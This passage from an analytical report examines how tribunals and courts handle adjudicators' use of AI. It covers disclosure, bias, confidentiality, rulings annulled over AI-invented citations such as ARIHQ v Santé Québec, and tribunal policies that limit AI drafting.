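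Comparisons with other cases need similar care. In VP Evans, HMRC relied on an earlier tribunal decision about the same tax scheme. McNall gave that decision no weight because he knew only what the parties had told him about it, but the parties could at least argue over its relevance. If an AI tool had drawn on the decision without the taxpayers' knowledge, they could not have responded to it.

### Recommendations and scores

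What fairness requires is less clear when a tool recommends an outcome. Some recommendations rest only on the file. If a clerk writes a memo suggesting that the member postpone the eviction for 30 days, deliberative secrecy normally protects the memo, and the parties have already had a chance to argue about postponement. An AI draft that proposes the same thing for the same reasons adds no new evidence.

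But the draft may influence the member more than a memo would, particularly if the member reads it before forming a view. The Council of Europe would give all parties equal access to AI output, which could include such a draft. Access would let the tenant point out that the draft does not address the furnace, but it would also invite the parties to argue against a text that the member may already have rejected. Fairness probably does not require disclosure if the member reads the file and reaches a view before seeing the draft, but the case for disclosure is much stronger if the member starts from the draft.

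The parties should always see a score based on other cases before the member relies on it. Suppose a tool gives the landlord an 87% chance of winning. The tenant can't answer this without knowing which facts the tool used and which past cases it was trained on. She might then point out that the model has no data on repairs, or that most of the tenants in those cases never attended their hearings. Even an accurate score would show only how often similar tenants lost, not whether she should lose. The safest course is to keep the score from the member, as the US Social Security Administration's appeals office decided to do with its own predictions.

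### The case for and against routine disclosure

A tribunal could require members to disclose any use of AI even when fairness does not require notice. *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, an advisory body in Australia, compares disclosure rules in several places. Colombia requires judges and court staff to disclose whether and how they used AI, and which tools they used. California tells judges to consider disclosure when AI creates content for the public. New Zealand tells judges and tribunal members that they need not disclose their use of chatbots. The Commission also lists Canada's Federal Court among those that require disclosure, but that court has promised only to consult the public before using AI in its judgments, not to tell the parties in each case.

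A working group of the New York City Bar Association, whose report the Commission discusses, argues that disclosure holds judges accountable for how they use AI, lets the public object to inappropriate uses, and helps appeal courts review the decision. The case for disclosure is stronger because deliberative secrecy normally prevents parties from questioning a member afterwards. A member who must describe the AI's role may also check its output more carefully.

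Opponents of disclosure reply that members already use help without announcing it. Orders do not list the clerk who drafted a paragraph or the template that supplied the headings. Slaw notes that human adjudicators sometimes copy most of their reasons from one party's submissions. The Supreme Court of Victoria opposed disclosure of AI that only supports a decision. It told the Commission that its reasons for decision "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct any errors in them.

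Disclosure could also lead to weak appeals. A landlord might challenge a sound ruling just because the member used AI to shorten a paragraph, leaving the tenant uncertain about her home for months. Members who expect this may avoid useful tools or hide their use of them.

A notice may also give parties very little information. The Irish Legal News article about VP Evans ends by disclosing that ChatGPT assisted with it, but readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT corrected the spelling or wrote the whole article. If every order carried a similar sentence, parties would soon stop reading it. By contrast, a draft of UNESCO's guidelines for courts would have judges put AI-written text in quotation marks and cite the tool. That rule is precise, but hard to apply once a member has rewritten half of a paragraph.

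The comparison with clerks is convincing for spelling and formatting but less so for summaries, because a tribunal can ask a clerk why something is missing, and one clerk's bad habit does not affect every case. The Supreme Court of Victoria's argument also has a gap, since reasons that omit the furnace may look complete. The objections to uninformative notices, however, are sound.

The Commission's compromise is a public inventory of the AI tools that courts make available, but individual judges would not have to disclose tools that only support their work. An inventory would help legal clinics and researchers, but a tenant could not learn from it whether a tool had summarised her evidence. A better rule would exempt spelling and formatting but require a specific statement when AI has summarised evidence, drafted reasons or suggested a result. McNall's account is a good model because he described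 the task, how he checked the output and what he did not use AI for.

### Duties on parties and on members

Many tribunals and courts expect more disclosure from parties than from members. The Ontario Land Tribunal, which hears disputes about land use, has a *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Tribunal Proceedings* that applies to hearings starting on or after 30 March 2026. A party who uses AI to generate content in a document must declare this in the first paragraph, identify the paragraphs that contain the content and name the person who checked them. Nobody has to declare AI that only suggested changes. The tribunal will not hold a declaration against a party, but it may order a party to pay costs if a declaration is missing or false.

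Other rules are looser. The Supreme Court of Victoria's 2024 guidelines said parties should ordinarily tell each other if they used AI, as The Lawyer Mag's *Victorian, Queensland Supreme Courts publish guidelines for AI use* reports. The Caribbean Court of Justice requires disclosure only when the court asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

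There are reasons to treat parties differently from tribunal members. A party's opponent has to respond to its filings, sometimes within days, and needs to know if a citation may be false. Members have a duty to be impartial and often have to explain their decisions. But a false citation in a ruling does more damage than one in a party's argument, because the ruling binds people.

The Ontario Land Tribunal's members do not use AI to make decisions or analyse evidence, so the tribunal may see no need for them to declare AI use. But a ban does not help a party who suspects that a member has broken it. The declaration required of parties would work just as well for members if a tribunal allowed them to use AI. The Council of Europe takes a more balanced approach, recommending that procedural rules require parties to disclose their use of AI and giving parties the right to know which parts of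 a ruling were AI-assisted.

A government department may resist disclosure even when it has power over the other side. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, suspected that HMRC was using AI to reject claims because its letters contained similar wording. He made a freedom of information request in December 2023 (SCL, *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, 2025). HMRC argued that an answer could help fraudulent claimants. In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to disclose whether it had used AI and, if so, when (Craggs, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, 2025). Few people with a benefit appeal or an eviction hearing could wait more than a year for such an answer.

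### Bias, independence and confidentiality

A tool can treat some parties worse than others without anyone intending it. Suppose a summariser mentions complaints about repairs in 80% of files where the tenant's messages are in English, but in only 60% where they are in Portuguese. No tenant could discover this from her own case. Even a clinic with ten files in each language could not be sure, because the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of *n* files is about:

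√(0.8 × 0.2/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n) = √(0.4/n)

With ten files in each group, this is 20 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. With 100 in each, it is about 6 points, so a gap of 20 would be hard to dismiss as chance. Tribunals have enough files to run this test, but individual parties do not. The Council of Europe recommends regular bias audits, including tests that change one detail of a case to see whether the output changes. Publishing the results would be more useful to parties than a general warning that AI can be biased.

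A tribunal's independence depends partly on who controls the tool. If the ministry that refuses a benefit also supplies the software that summarises the appeals, it could set the software to highlight signs of undeclared income. Every sentence in the summary could be true, but one party to the appeal would have influenced what the member notices. The government is not a party in ordinary eviction cases, but it sets housing policy. Configuring a drafting tool to propose the shortest possible postponement would have much the same effect as a manager telling members to evict faster.

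Parties should know who supplied and configured such a tool, because they cannot object to a conflict of interest they don't know about. But telling the tenant that a ministry controls the software does not make the hearing fair. The Council of Europe recommends that the judiciary keep exclusive control of its technology and data, and be able to change suppliers and audit the algorithms. Judges should also be free to decline AI suggestions without having to justify it. In VP Evans, the approved tool came through the judiciary's own platform, not from HMRC, which was a party.

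The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that a private developer's technical choices can build in bias and that trade secrets may prevent a court from finding it. Justice Perry of Australia's Federal Court has also warned that foreign states could use privately developed tools for interference or surveillance.

Confidentiality matters even if the ruling is correct. An eviction file may contain bank statements, a child's medical records or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. CEPEJ warns that when legal professionals use unofficial AI services, the data may go to the supplier's servers abroad and help train later models. It recommends contracts that forbid training on court data without permission and require deletion after a set period. In England and Wales, updated guidance in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) tells judges and tribunal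 members not to enter private information into public AI tools and explains where to report it if they do.

If a member pastes such a file into a public chatbot, the tribunal should promptly tell the people concerned, because they may need to protect themselves whether or not the chatbot affected the ruling. The tribunal should also tell parties, before they file evidence, whether an outside company will process it, so they can ask for special handling of an address or a medical report.

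### What a tenant without a lawyer could do

Suppose the tenant in the example receives an eviction order with the sentence "AI assisted in preparing this order". She has 15 days to ask for a review. She cannot tell from that sentence whether the AI translated her messages, added up the rent or wrote the whole order, so she still has to find the mistakes herself. She might spend those days arguing about AI instead of pointing out that the order leaves out the furnace and overstates her debt by $1,800.

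She could do much more if she received, before the hearing, a one-page list in Portuguese and English of the evidence the tool had found. If the list mentioned only unpaid rent, she would see that her photographs were missing. It might also show her that the hearing was not only about rent. Adjudicators at the Landlord and Tenant Board often run hearings by asking questions themselves, according to Ontario Landlord and Tenant Law's *Ontario Landlord and Tenant Board* (2012), so a member could go through the list with her and ask what was missing.

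Some tenants would not open the list, and others might mistake it for a decision and stay away from the hearing. The tribunal should therefore explain what the list is for and never treat silence as agreement. A large landlord would also learn more from these lists than a tenant would. After a few hundred cases, its agents would know which wording the tool tends to pick up, whereas most tenants would see only one list.

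If 200 tenants in 1,000 cases sent corrections and each correction took five minutes to read, members would spend about 17 hours on them, a small fraction of the time they need to read the files. But if a manager treated the corrections as a substitute for reading the files, the tenants who did not reply would depend entirely on the software, and they are likely to include many of those least able to spot its mistakes.

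## How courts decide whether the member or the AI made the ruling

If the tenant in the invented eviction case suspects that AI wrote her order, she can argue that the member never decided the case. Parties made the same argument about human helpers long before AI, and judges have mostly applied that older law to AI. They ask whether the person appointed by the statute or the parties actually made the decision.

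### Help from clerks, assistants and parties

The ban on delegation covers judgment but not clerical work. In Canada, a statute can relax the ban expressly or by implication, according to *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a commentary by the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes. Even then, a court will check that rules or criteria limit what the delegate can decide.

Drafting is harder to classify, because choosing the words of a ruling partly means choosing the reasons. In *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered a case in which a trainee lawyer, Dario Milo, had written the first draft of an arbitration award. Milo recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) that the arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, shared his views on the dispute and gave directions for the award, then restructured and edited the draft. The losing company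 learned of Milo's role from Reynolds' detailed bill and accused Reynolds of delegating the decision.

The court found no misconduct. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The deciding question was whether Reynolds had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". He had formed his views before anyone wrote the draft, an advantage that a member using AI may lack.

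A judge may even copy the wording of a ruling from one side. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), a trial judge held a hospital, a nurse and several doctors liable for a baby's brain damage. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not in itself invalidate a ruling. Courts presume that judges do their job, so a challenger must show that a reasonable, informed person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently.

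This judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The Supreme Court then examined his findings on their merits and upheld liability against only one doctor. Although the judge had made up his own mind, he had got much of the case wrong.

### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) appears to be the first case in which a court set aside an AI-drafted arbitration award, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary for arbitration lawyers. The case concerned Centre de Santé Osman, a company that houses adults for a public health authority. Osman sought about $1,225,000 for a period when it had places available but no residents. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021.

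An agreement between the province and ARIHQ, the association that represents such companies, allowed 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The association sent its notice on 1 August 2024, almost three years after the refusal. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. In July 2025 he heard half a day of argument on whether the claim was too late, and a month later dismissed the claim.

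The association challenged the deadline under Quebec's Civil Code, which does not let a contract change the time limit for suing, set at three years for a breach of contract. The arbitrator held that the 90-day clause did not change that limit, and his own analysis cited five authorities: an article, three court rulings and an arbitration award.

The three court rulings and the arbitration award that the arbitrator cited did not exist. The references for the court rulings led to unrelated decisions, and the legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that there was no such award. A real ruling with a similar reference number concerned a 30-day deadline in Quebec's Labour Code, but the arbitrator had cited his source for a 30-day deadline in a contract.

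Justice Martin Sheehan first rejected the argument that the award was contrary to public order. In Quebec, an arbitrator's mistake about the law is not a ground for annulment. In any case, the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a clause requiring a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days, so the arbitrator could have supported his conclusion with a real ruling.

Sheehan annulled the award anyway, because the parties did not get the procedure they had agreed to. They had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to have him decide the case and write the reasons. Sheehan treated writing the reasons as part of deciding the case, since people often discover that a first impression is wrong when they try to justify it. He also relied on the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, which exists so that an award reflects the arbitrator's own opinion. Researchers, clerks, translators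 and colleagues may still help, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the writing.

The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find that something is more likely than not, and anyone could see that the references led to other cases. The authority also cited Federal Court rulings that rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan found that these rulings did not help the authority, because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. The government describes Chinook as a display tool that does not use AI to make decisions.

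The invented authorities led to annulment because the arbitrator's reasoning depended on them. They were the only authorities in his own analysis, and all the others appeared in his summary of the parties' arguments. A party could reasonably think he would have reconsidered if he had checked them. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result, and that this had probably affected the outcome. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

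Invented citations may not show that the arbitrator delegated the decision. He may have decided for himself that a notice sent almost three years late was too late, then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless research, but the decision would still be his. The judgment lists no lawyer for him and records no explanation from him, so Sheehan had to infer what happened from the award. Even so, the validity of the clause was the main legal question, and an arbitrator who answers it using only rulings he has never read has hardly exercised his own judgment.

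### How far the Quebec ruling reaches

Sheehan wrote that a court need not set aside an award just because it contains wrong citations or because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool, since AI may have played a minimal part or affected only a minor issue. A court should consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it influenced the result. In the eviction case, the invented ruling about registered letters would be central if the member used it to reject the tenant's defence, but peripheral if the member had also found, on good evidence, that the landlord repaired the furnace in February.

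Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling lets adjudicators draft with AI. Torkin Manes takes it to mean they cannot delegate the drafting of a decision to AI. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the court required the arbitrator to remain personally responsible for the reasoning and authorities, but did not prohibit AI. Gowling WLG, another Canadian law firm, considers the use of AI improper when something other than the arbitrator takes over the reasoning and writing.

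The judgment partly supports each view. One passage requires the chosen arbitrator to write the decision without delegating to third parties, but a later one accepts that some awards drafted with AI may stand. The later passage is the better guide because it deals with AI directly. Neither these commentaries nor Milo's article of 29 September 2026 mentions an appeal.

ARIHQ concerned a private arbitration, so it offers only limited guidance for tribunals. The rule against delegation should be at least as strict for a tribunal member, because the legislature has chosen who holds the power, but the consequences of a breach may differ. A Quebec court reviewing an arbitration award may not consider whether the arbitrator was right, so it could not have upheld the ARIHQ award on the ground that real cases supported it. A court reviewing a tribunal's ruling can examine its substance. Sheehan noted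 that such a court might uphold a reasonable ruling despite a flawed procedure, but left the question open.

### A stricter rule in India

The Supreme Court of India does not consider how much the invented material mattered. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a company law tribunal in Mumbai had relied on six precedents to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. Three of the citations matched no case, and the other three led to real judgments that did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted.

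The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not supplied the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appellate tribunal then repeated all six citations without noticing the problem. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings. It said that a decision that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the result. It expressed no view on who should win and asked the tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks.

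This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out who made the decision. It also gives tribunals a strong reason to check their citations. But it can harm the winning party over a mistake that made no difference. Suppose the member in the eviction case calculates the arrears correctly, considers the furnace carefully and cites one invented ruling on an undisputed point. Under the Indian rule, the landlord has to start again, and a two-month wait adds $3,600 to the debt. The order would probably stand under Sheehan's approach.

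The Indian rule also applies only to invented material. If an AI tool decided a case and wrote the ruling using only real precedents, the challenger would need another argument.

### Two South African rulings

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily) ordered that the children stay at their current school while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers listed 11 errors in that judgment, and the mother's lawyers agreed the list was accurate. Some citations led to the wrong case, some quotations combined passages from different judgments, and one cited case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, did not exist.

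All three appeal judges upheld the order because changing schools would harm the children, while paying the fees would not do the father irreparable harm. Two of the judges declined to discuss AI. The father's lawyer had accepted that the errors did not make the order void.

The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. But she did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a hearing before a court if she had been able to conclude that a machine had really made the decision. Instead, she applied the real law to the facts afresh and reached the same result. She also referred the acting judge to the body that regulates lawyers.

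Milo calls her opinion the common law world's leading discussion of the risks of judges delegating decisions to AI. But her comments on that subject did not decide the appeal, and the other two judges did not adopt them. Her solution was practical because it gave the parents a ruling based on real law without a long inquiry into how the first was made. It suits a case that a court can decide on paper, but a court that had to determine whether a furnace was working would need to hear witnesses.

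The second ruling came from South Africa's Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration, which handles employment disputes and more closely resembles a tribunal. In August 2026 one of its commissioners, Menzi Fakude, allowed six former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that shields a struggling company from legal proceedings while managers try to save it. According to *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (Broughton, 2026), Fakude relied on a Constitutional Court judgment that does not exist, and the citation he gave belongs to a case about spousal visas.

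Acting Judge Sean Snyman of the Labour Court thought Fakude must have used AI without checking the result, and called this a "fundamental failure of justice". But he held that the ruling was void because business rescue law barred the proceedings, as it would have even if every citation had been real. Snyman stopped the arbitration planned for 15 October, and a full review of Fakude's ruling was still to come.

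The judges in these cases decided less than readers might assume. Broughton, summarising Snyman's judgment, describes *FJL* as a case in which an acting judge "was found to have used AI hallucinations", but Opperman made no such finding. The article also credits Opperman with the call for "zero tolerance", but she was quoting the Supreme Court of India. Another Labour Court ruling, from July 2026, was only provisional. In *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, Moyo (2026) reports that the judge paused a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees until a court could review the chairperson's apparently invented authorities.

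### Proof when every citation is real

In all these cases, someone looked up a citation and found nothing or the wrong case. The courts then had to consider whether the invented material came from the decision-maker or from a party. Sheehan's examples of AI misuse by parties and lawyers include a 2025 ruling by Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board.

An invented case is strong evidence of AI use, but its absence is very weak evidence that the member worked alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI drafted 300 of a tribunal's 1,000 rulings. Invented cases appear in 15 of these, and in one of the other 700, where the member copied a party's argument. If a ruling contains an invented case, the chance that AI drafted it is 15 in 16, or about 94%. If it contains none, the chance is:

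285 / (285 + 699) ≈ 29%

This is almost the same as the 30% chance before anyone looked. Better models and a quick database check would also remove the signs of AI use from most of the 15 rulings that now show them.

Looking for invented cases therefore catches careless members, who are not necessarily the ones who rely on AI most. A member who lets AI decide every case but checks the citations leaves no evidence of it, while one who reads the whole file, reaches a decision and asks a chatbot for one supporting case may face a court challenge and a professional complaint if that case is invented. Members who disclose their AI use, as Judge McNall did in VP Evans, also give a losing party more evidence for a challenge than those who don't.

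In *Cojocaru*, anyone could compare the ruling with the family's argument and see which paragraphs the judge had copied and where the ruling differed. Those differences helped to save the ruling. An AI draft normally stays on the member's computer. If the tenant could compare it with the final order, she might find that the member had rewritten half of it or changed only the date. Without the draft, she must rely on clues, such as a fact that appears nowhere in the file or a paragraph that also appears in other tenants' orders. These clues also have innocent explanations, since members make mistakes and tribunals use templates.

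### When a court could demand the prompts

In *You Couldn't Make it Up* (Administrative Law Matters), Canadian law professor Paul Daly suggests that a court might be justified in lifting deliberative secrecy if a ruling contains hallucinations or other signs of AI use. The decision-maker would then have to explain how they used AI and hand over the prompts they typed, which would give the court better evidence of whether they had made the decision at all.

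In *Tremblay* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that secrecy protects a tribunal's deliberations less completely than a court's. That secrecy can be lifted if a party gives valid reasons for believing that the tribunal did not follow the rules of fairness. A party should meet this test if the order relies on a made-up case, but not if the party merely thinks the prose sounds like a chatbot's, because then every losing party could question the member.

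The test is hard to meet without inside information, and sometimes even with it. In *Ellis-Don* (2001), a construction company obtained a leaked draft of a labour board's ruling, which was in its favor. After the full board met, the final ruling went against the company. The Supreme Court refused to presume that the meeting had been unfair. A tenant challenging an order that cites only real cases would have less evidence than the company did. To obtain the member's AI prompts, she would need evidence of how the member used AI, but the prompts may be the only such evidence.

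Prompts can help show whether the member or the AI made the ruling. If the member typed "I am postponing the eviction to 31 August because the landlord offered to wait. Write this up," that would be good evidence that the member had decided first, much as Reynolds had before Milo started drafting. "Read the file and write the order" would suggest that the member had not, although the member might still have studied the file afterwards and rewritten the result. Prompts do not show what the member read on paper or thought about away from the computer.

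Disclosure may also discourage a member from using a chatbot to test a doubt about a witness, since the landlord's lawyer could later read the exchange. A judge could reduce this problem by reading the prompts privately and releasing only those that show who decided. But secrecy should not protect the prompts completely, because using it to hide evidence that the opinion came from a machine would defeat the purpose Sheehan gave for secrecy in ARIHQ.

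### Whether AI can improve reasons

Daly argues that generative AI could help decision-makers give reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than they could write unaided. This is a serious argument at a busy tribunal, where a member with no legal training may know why a tenant's evidence is unconvincing but struggle to explain it in an order. An AI tool could turn the member's rough notes into clear paragraphs, flag an issue the notes omit, such as the furnace, and help the tenant understand why she lost.

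Blake (2026) takes the opposite view in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, drawing on the risks that Sheehan listed. These include hallucination and the rigidity of programmed logic, which Sheehan considered incompatible with discretion. The point about rigidity applies more to older rule-based software than to language models, which can produce a different answer each time and can weigh circumstances if asked.

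A stronger objection is that a court that reads only the signed order cannot tell whether the member weighed the evidence or accepted the AI's first draft. Courts have treated a careful explanation as a sign of careful thought, partly because it used to be hard to write one without thinking about the case. A language model removes much of that difficulty. It could write a convincing order for the landlord and an equally convincing one for the tenant from the same eviction file.

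When AI supplies a fluent explanation, the member may also miss mistakes they would have noticed by writing it themselves. For example, someone who has to explain in their own words why a freezing flat is not a serious breach may realise while writing that it is. Human assistants can cause the same problem, but few members have had one who could draft every order within a minute.

Daly's claim is therefore most convincing when the member has already settled the findings and the result, and uses AI only to help express them. It is much weaker when AI supplies the justification. Daly warns that a "lazy decision-maker" may let AI decide, and suggests that tribunals could use internal tools that mark AI-generated text. Marking would show which sentences came from AI, but not how much thought the member gave them before adopting them.

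### Reasonableness review

Daly's words "justified, transparent and intelligible" echo the main Canadian authority on judicial review, *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. She had relied on a junior analyst's report, which the Supreme Court of Canada treated as her reasons. The court found the decision unreasonable because of gaps in the reasoning, but did not object that an analyst had written the report.

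Under *Vavilov*, a reviewing court starts with the reasons and asks whether they follow a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. The challenger must show a serious flaw. The reasons must address the central arguments and be especially thorough when the decision has severe consequences for someone, such as eviction.

AI-drafted reasons can pass this test if they address the evidence and apply the right law, and a court may find them reasonable whoever wrote the first draft. Better drafting could make a ruling harder to overturn without making it more accurate. A court that looked only at the reasons would never reach the question in *ARIHQ* of whether the appointed person decided. The tenant would have to raise that question separately, as a matter of delegation or procedural fairness. If she could prove that the member had signed the draft without reading it, a sensible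 explanation in the draft should not be enough to uphold the order. In *Pintarich* (2018), a case about a computer-generated tax letter, the Federal Court of Australia also treated a mental process as part of making a decision.

Under *Vavilov*, judges also should not normally supply their own reasons to fill a fundamental gap in a tribunal's decision. If a tribunal had written the *ARIHQ* award, a court could not simply replace the five invented authorities with the real ruling on builders' notices and call the original reasons sound. But it could decline to send the case back if the result was inevitable.

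In many cases, a tenant does not need to prove that AI was involved. When an appeal from the Landlord and Tenant Board raises a question of law, *Vavilov* requires the court to decide it without deferring to the member. If the order applied an invented rule about registered letters, the tenant could show that no such rule exists without proving whether the member or the AI made it up. She could not appeal the inflated arrears figure, because it is an error of fact.

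The order's failure to mention the furnace is harder to classify. If the tenant told the member about the furnace, she can argue that the member ignored a central issue or failed to apply the rule that a serious breach by the landlord prevents eviction. But a better drafting tool might have included a smooth paragraph explaining that the problem was minor and the landlord had responded reasonably. If the evidence could support that view, a court would probably accept it, even if the member had never looked at the photographs.

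## What tribunals allow their own members to do with AI

A court reviews an order only after the member has signed it, and it can rarely tell how the member used AI. A tribunal can act earlier by telling its members which AI tools they may use and for what. The published rules are recent and mostly short. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 82 of the 249 bodies had AI rules for parties. Rules for members, where they exist, are often a few sentences in the same document.

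### Bans

Tribunals Ontario states in its business plan for 2026 to 2029 that adjudicators may not use "Copilot Chat or any AI tools". Copilot Chat is the only generative AI tool that Ontario's public service has approved. In its *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Tribunal Proceedings* (2025), Tribunals Ontario tells parties that members "do not use AI to write decisions or analyze evidence", which describes what members do but doesn't prohibit them from using AI.

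Tribunals Ontario explains that adjudicators' work of dealing with the public and resolving disputes depends on trust and transparency. This is as much a reason to tell parties about AI use as to ban it, and it applies however accurate the tools are.

Staff may use Copilot, including to summarise and organise complex information. The plan does not specify whether they may do this with case files. If a staff lawyer used Copilot to comment on a member's draft order, AI-written text could reach the ruling without the member using an AI tool.

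The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Practice Direction* uses the same words about writing decisions and analysing evidence. It adds that the direction is not one of the tribunal's rules of procedure, so a party who suspected a breach would probably have to argue that the member improperly delegated the decision or that the process was unfair. The ban covers only members. The tribunal's support staff work for the Administrative Tribunals Support Service, whose strategy, *AI at ATSSC*, includes a pilot of AI editing tools.

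### What the wording changes

Suppose the member in the eviction case has read the file, decided that the broken furnace is a serious breach, and wants an AI tool to turn a page of notes into an order. Tribunals Ontario's practice direction rules this out because the tool would be writing the decision. The Ontario Land Tribunal's paragraph is almost identical, except that its members do not use AI to "make decisions or analyze evidence". Read literally, this wording lets a member who has already decided the case use AI to write the order.

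The Ontario Land Tribunal may not have intended the difference between the two texts. The difference would matter less to a judge who agreed with Justice Sheehan, in the Quebec arbitration case, that writing the reasons is part of deciding. But a member who wanted to use a drafting tool could defend doing so under only one of the texts.

Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, states in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities* that its judges do not use AI to decide or to analyse the evidence "in their stead". This qualification seems to allow AI to analyse the evidence as long as the judge does so too. The Canadian International Trade Tribunal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* rules out generative AI only for making decisions and does not mention summaries or drafts. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement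 on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (2026) has a similar ban, but adds that each decision reflects the members' own evaluation of the evidence, which a member who had read only a summary could not honestly claim.

"Analyze" is no clearer than "make". Putting the tenant's photographs in date order probably isn't analysis, but summarising her messages probably is, because that involves selecting what to leave out.

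Listing permitted and prohibited tasks avoids some of these arguments. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada bars members from using AI to analyse evidence, explore facts or issues, decide a case or write decisions (*The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI*, 2026). It does use AI to caption video hearings, proofread decisions that members have written, help editors translate finished decisions, and produce informal transcripts. The transcripts carry the most risk, but members can check them against the recording.

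### Permission for limited tasks

Several tribunals allow AI to work on language but not on the substance of a case. Under the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's *Practice Note* (2026), members will not ask AI "or anyone else" to decide for them. Deciding includes analysing evidence and writing reasons, but the tribunal may use AI to edit or translate decisions. The Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada's *Policy on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) bars members from using AI to make their decisions but lets them use it to correct grammar and style.

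Editing can still change the substance of a decision. Suppose a member writes "I do not accept the tenant's evidence about the heating" and asks a chatbot to make it clearer. The chatbot may add "because she provided no temperature readings", a reason the member never had. A rule that allowed AI to suggest changes but required the member to type them in would make this less likely.

The Veterans Review and Appeal Board, which hears appeals about benefits for Canadian veterans, goes further. Its members may use AI to find documents, create summaries, do research and make text more readable. They must use federally approved tools and verify the output. AI may not generate "the reasoning that determines the outcome of a case". The Board does not specify whether the summaries may cover medical evidence, where an omission would do the most harm.

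Quebec's judges have much more detailed guidance. On 31 August 2026, the heads of the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines are recommendations and don't apply to tribunal members. They advise judges not to use AI to reason about the law, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft any part of the analysis. Judges may consider it for a few secondary tasks, such as building a chronology from facts they have already identified or finding information in a specific document.

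Judges may also consider using AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document. The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which reproduces who said or wrote what and in what order, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible and is reserved for the judge.

This distinction works well for an index or a chronology but less well for a summary. A tool that reduces the tenant's 40 pages to one has to leave out most of their content. If it leaves out the message about the coughing baby, it has in effect treated that message as irrelevant, even if every sentence in the summary is purely descriptive.

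The Quebec guidelines also limit the AI use they permit by advising judges not to give an AI tool any confidential or identifying information, draft judgments, or notes on a current case. An eviction file identifies the tenant on nearly every page, so a judge who followed this advice could summarise very little of it with AI. According to an annex, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

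France's administrative courts, which hear disputes between individuals and public authorities, adopted a charter with a similar effect in December 2025. The charter of the Conseil d'État, the highest of these courts, covers judges, clerks, temporary staff and trainees. They may not use AI to establish facts, interpret the law, apply it to a case or propose a result. They also may not upload case documents to an outside AI service, even to correct the spelling or find one page among hundreds. This applies even if names are removed, because other details can identify a person. Staff may still use chatbots to summarise public documents or search for earlier rulings.

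These limits are hard to apply to legal research. The charter bars AI from interpreting case law, but one of its examples describes a judge copying an AI-written overview of earlier rulings into a note on a case. A tool cannot write such an overview without interpreting the rulings, yet the only objection in the charter is that the judge is solely responsible if the overview misses the leading ruling or misreads one.

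The Council of Europe's CEPEJ guidelines are mainly for the authorities that run courts. They allow AI to help with routine judicial documents and, under strict conditions, with researching facts and law, but its output must never bind the judge. Under the guidelines, courts should consider conventional software first, use generative AI only where the alternatives work poorly, and be able to withdraw a tool that fails. CEPEJ prefers custom tools to general ones, but among survey respondents whose courts used generative AI, 74% reported off-the-shelf products such as Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% reported custom ones.

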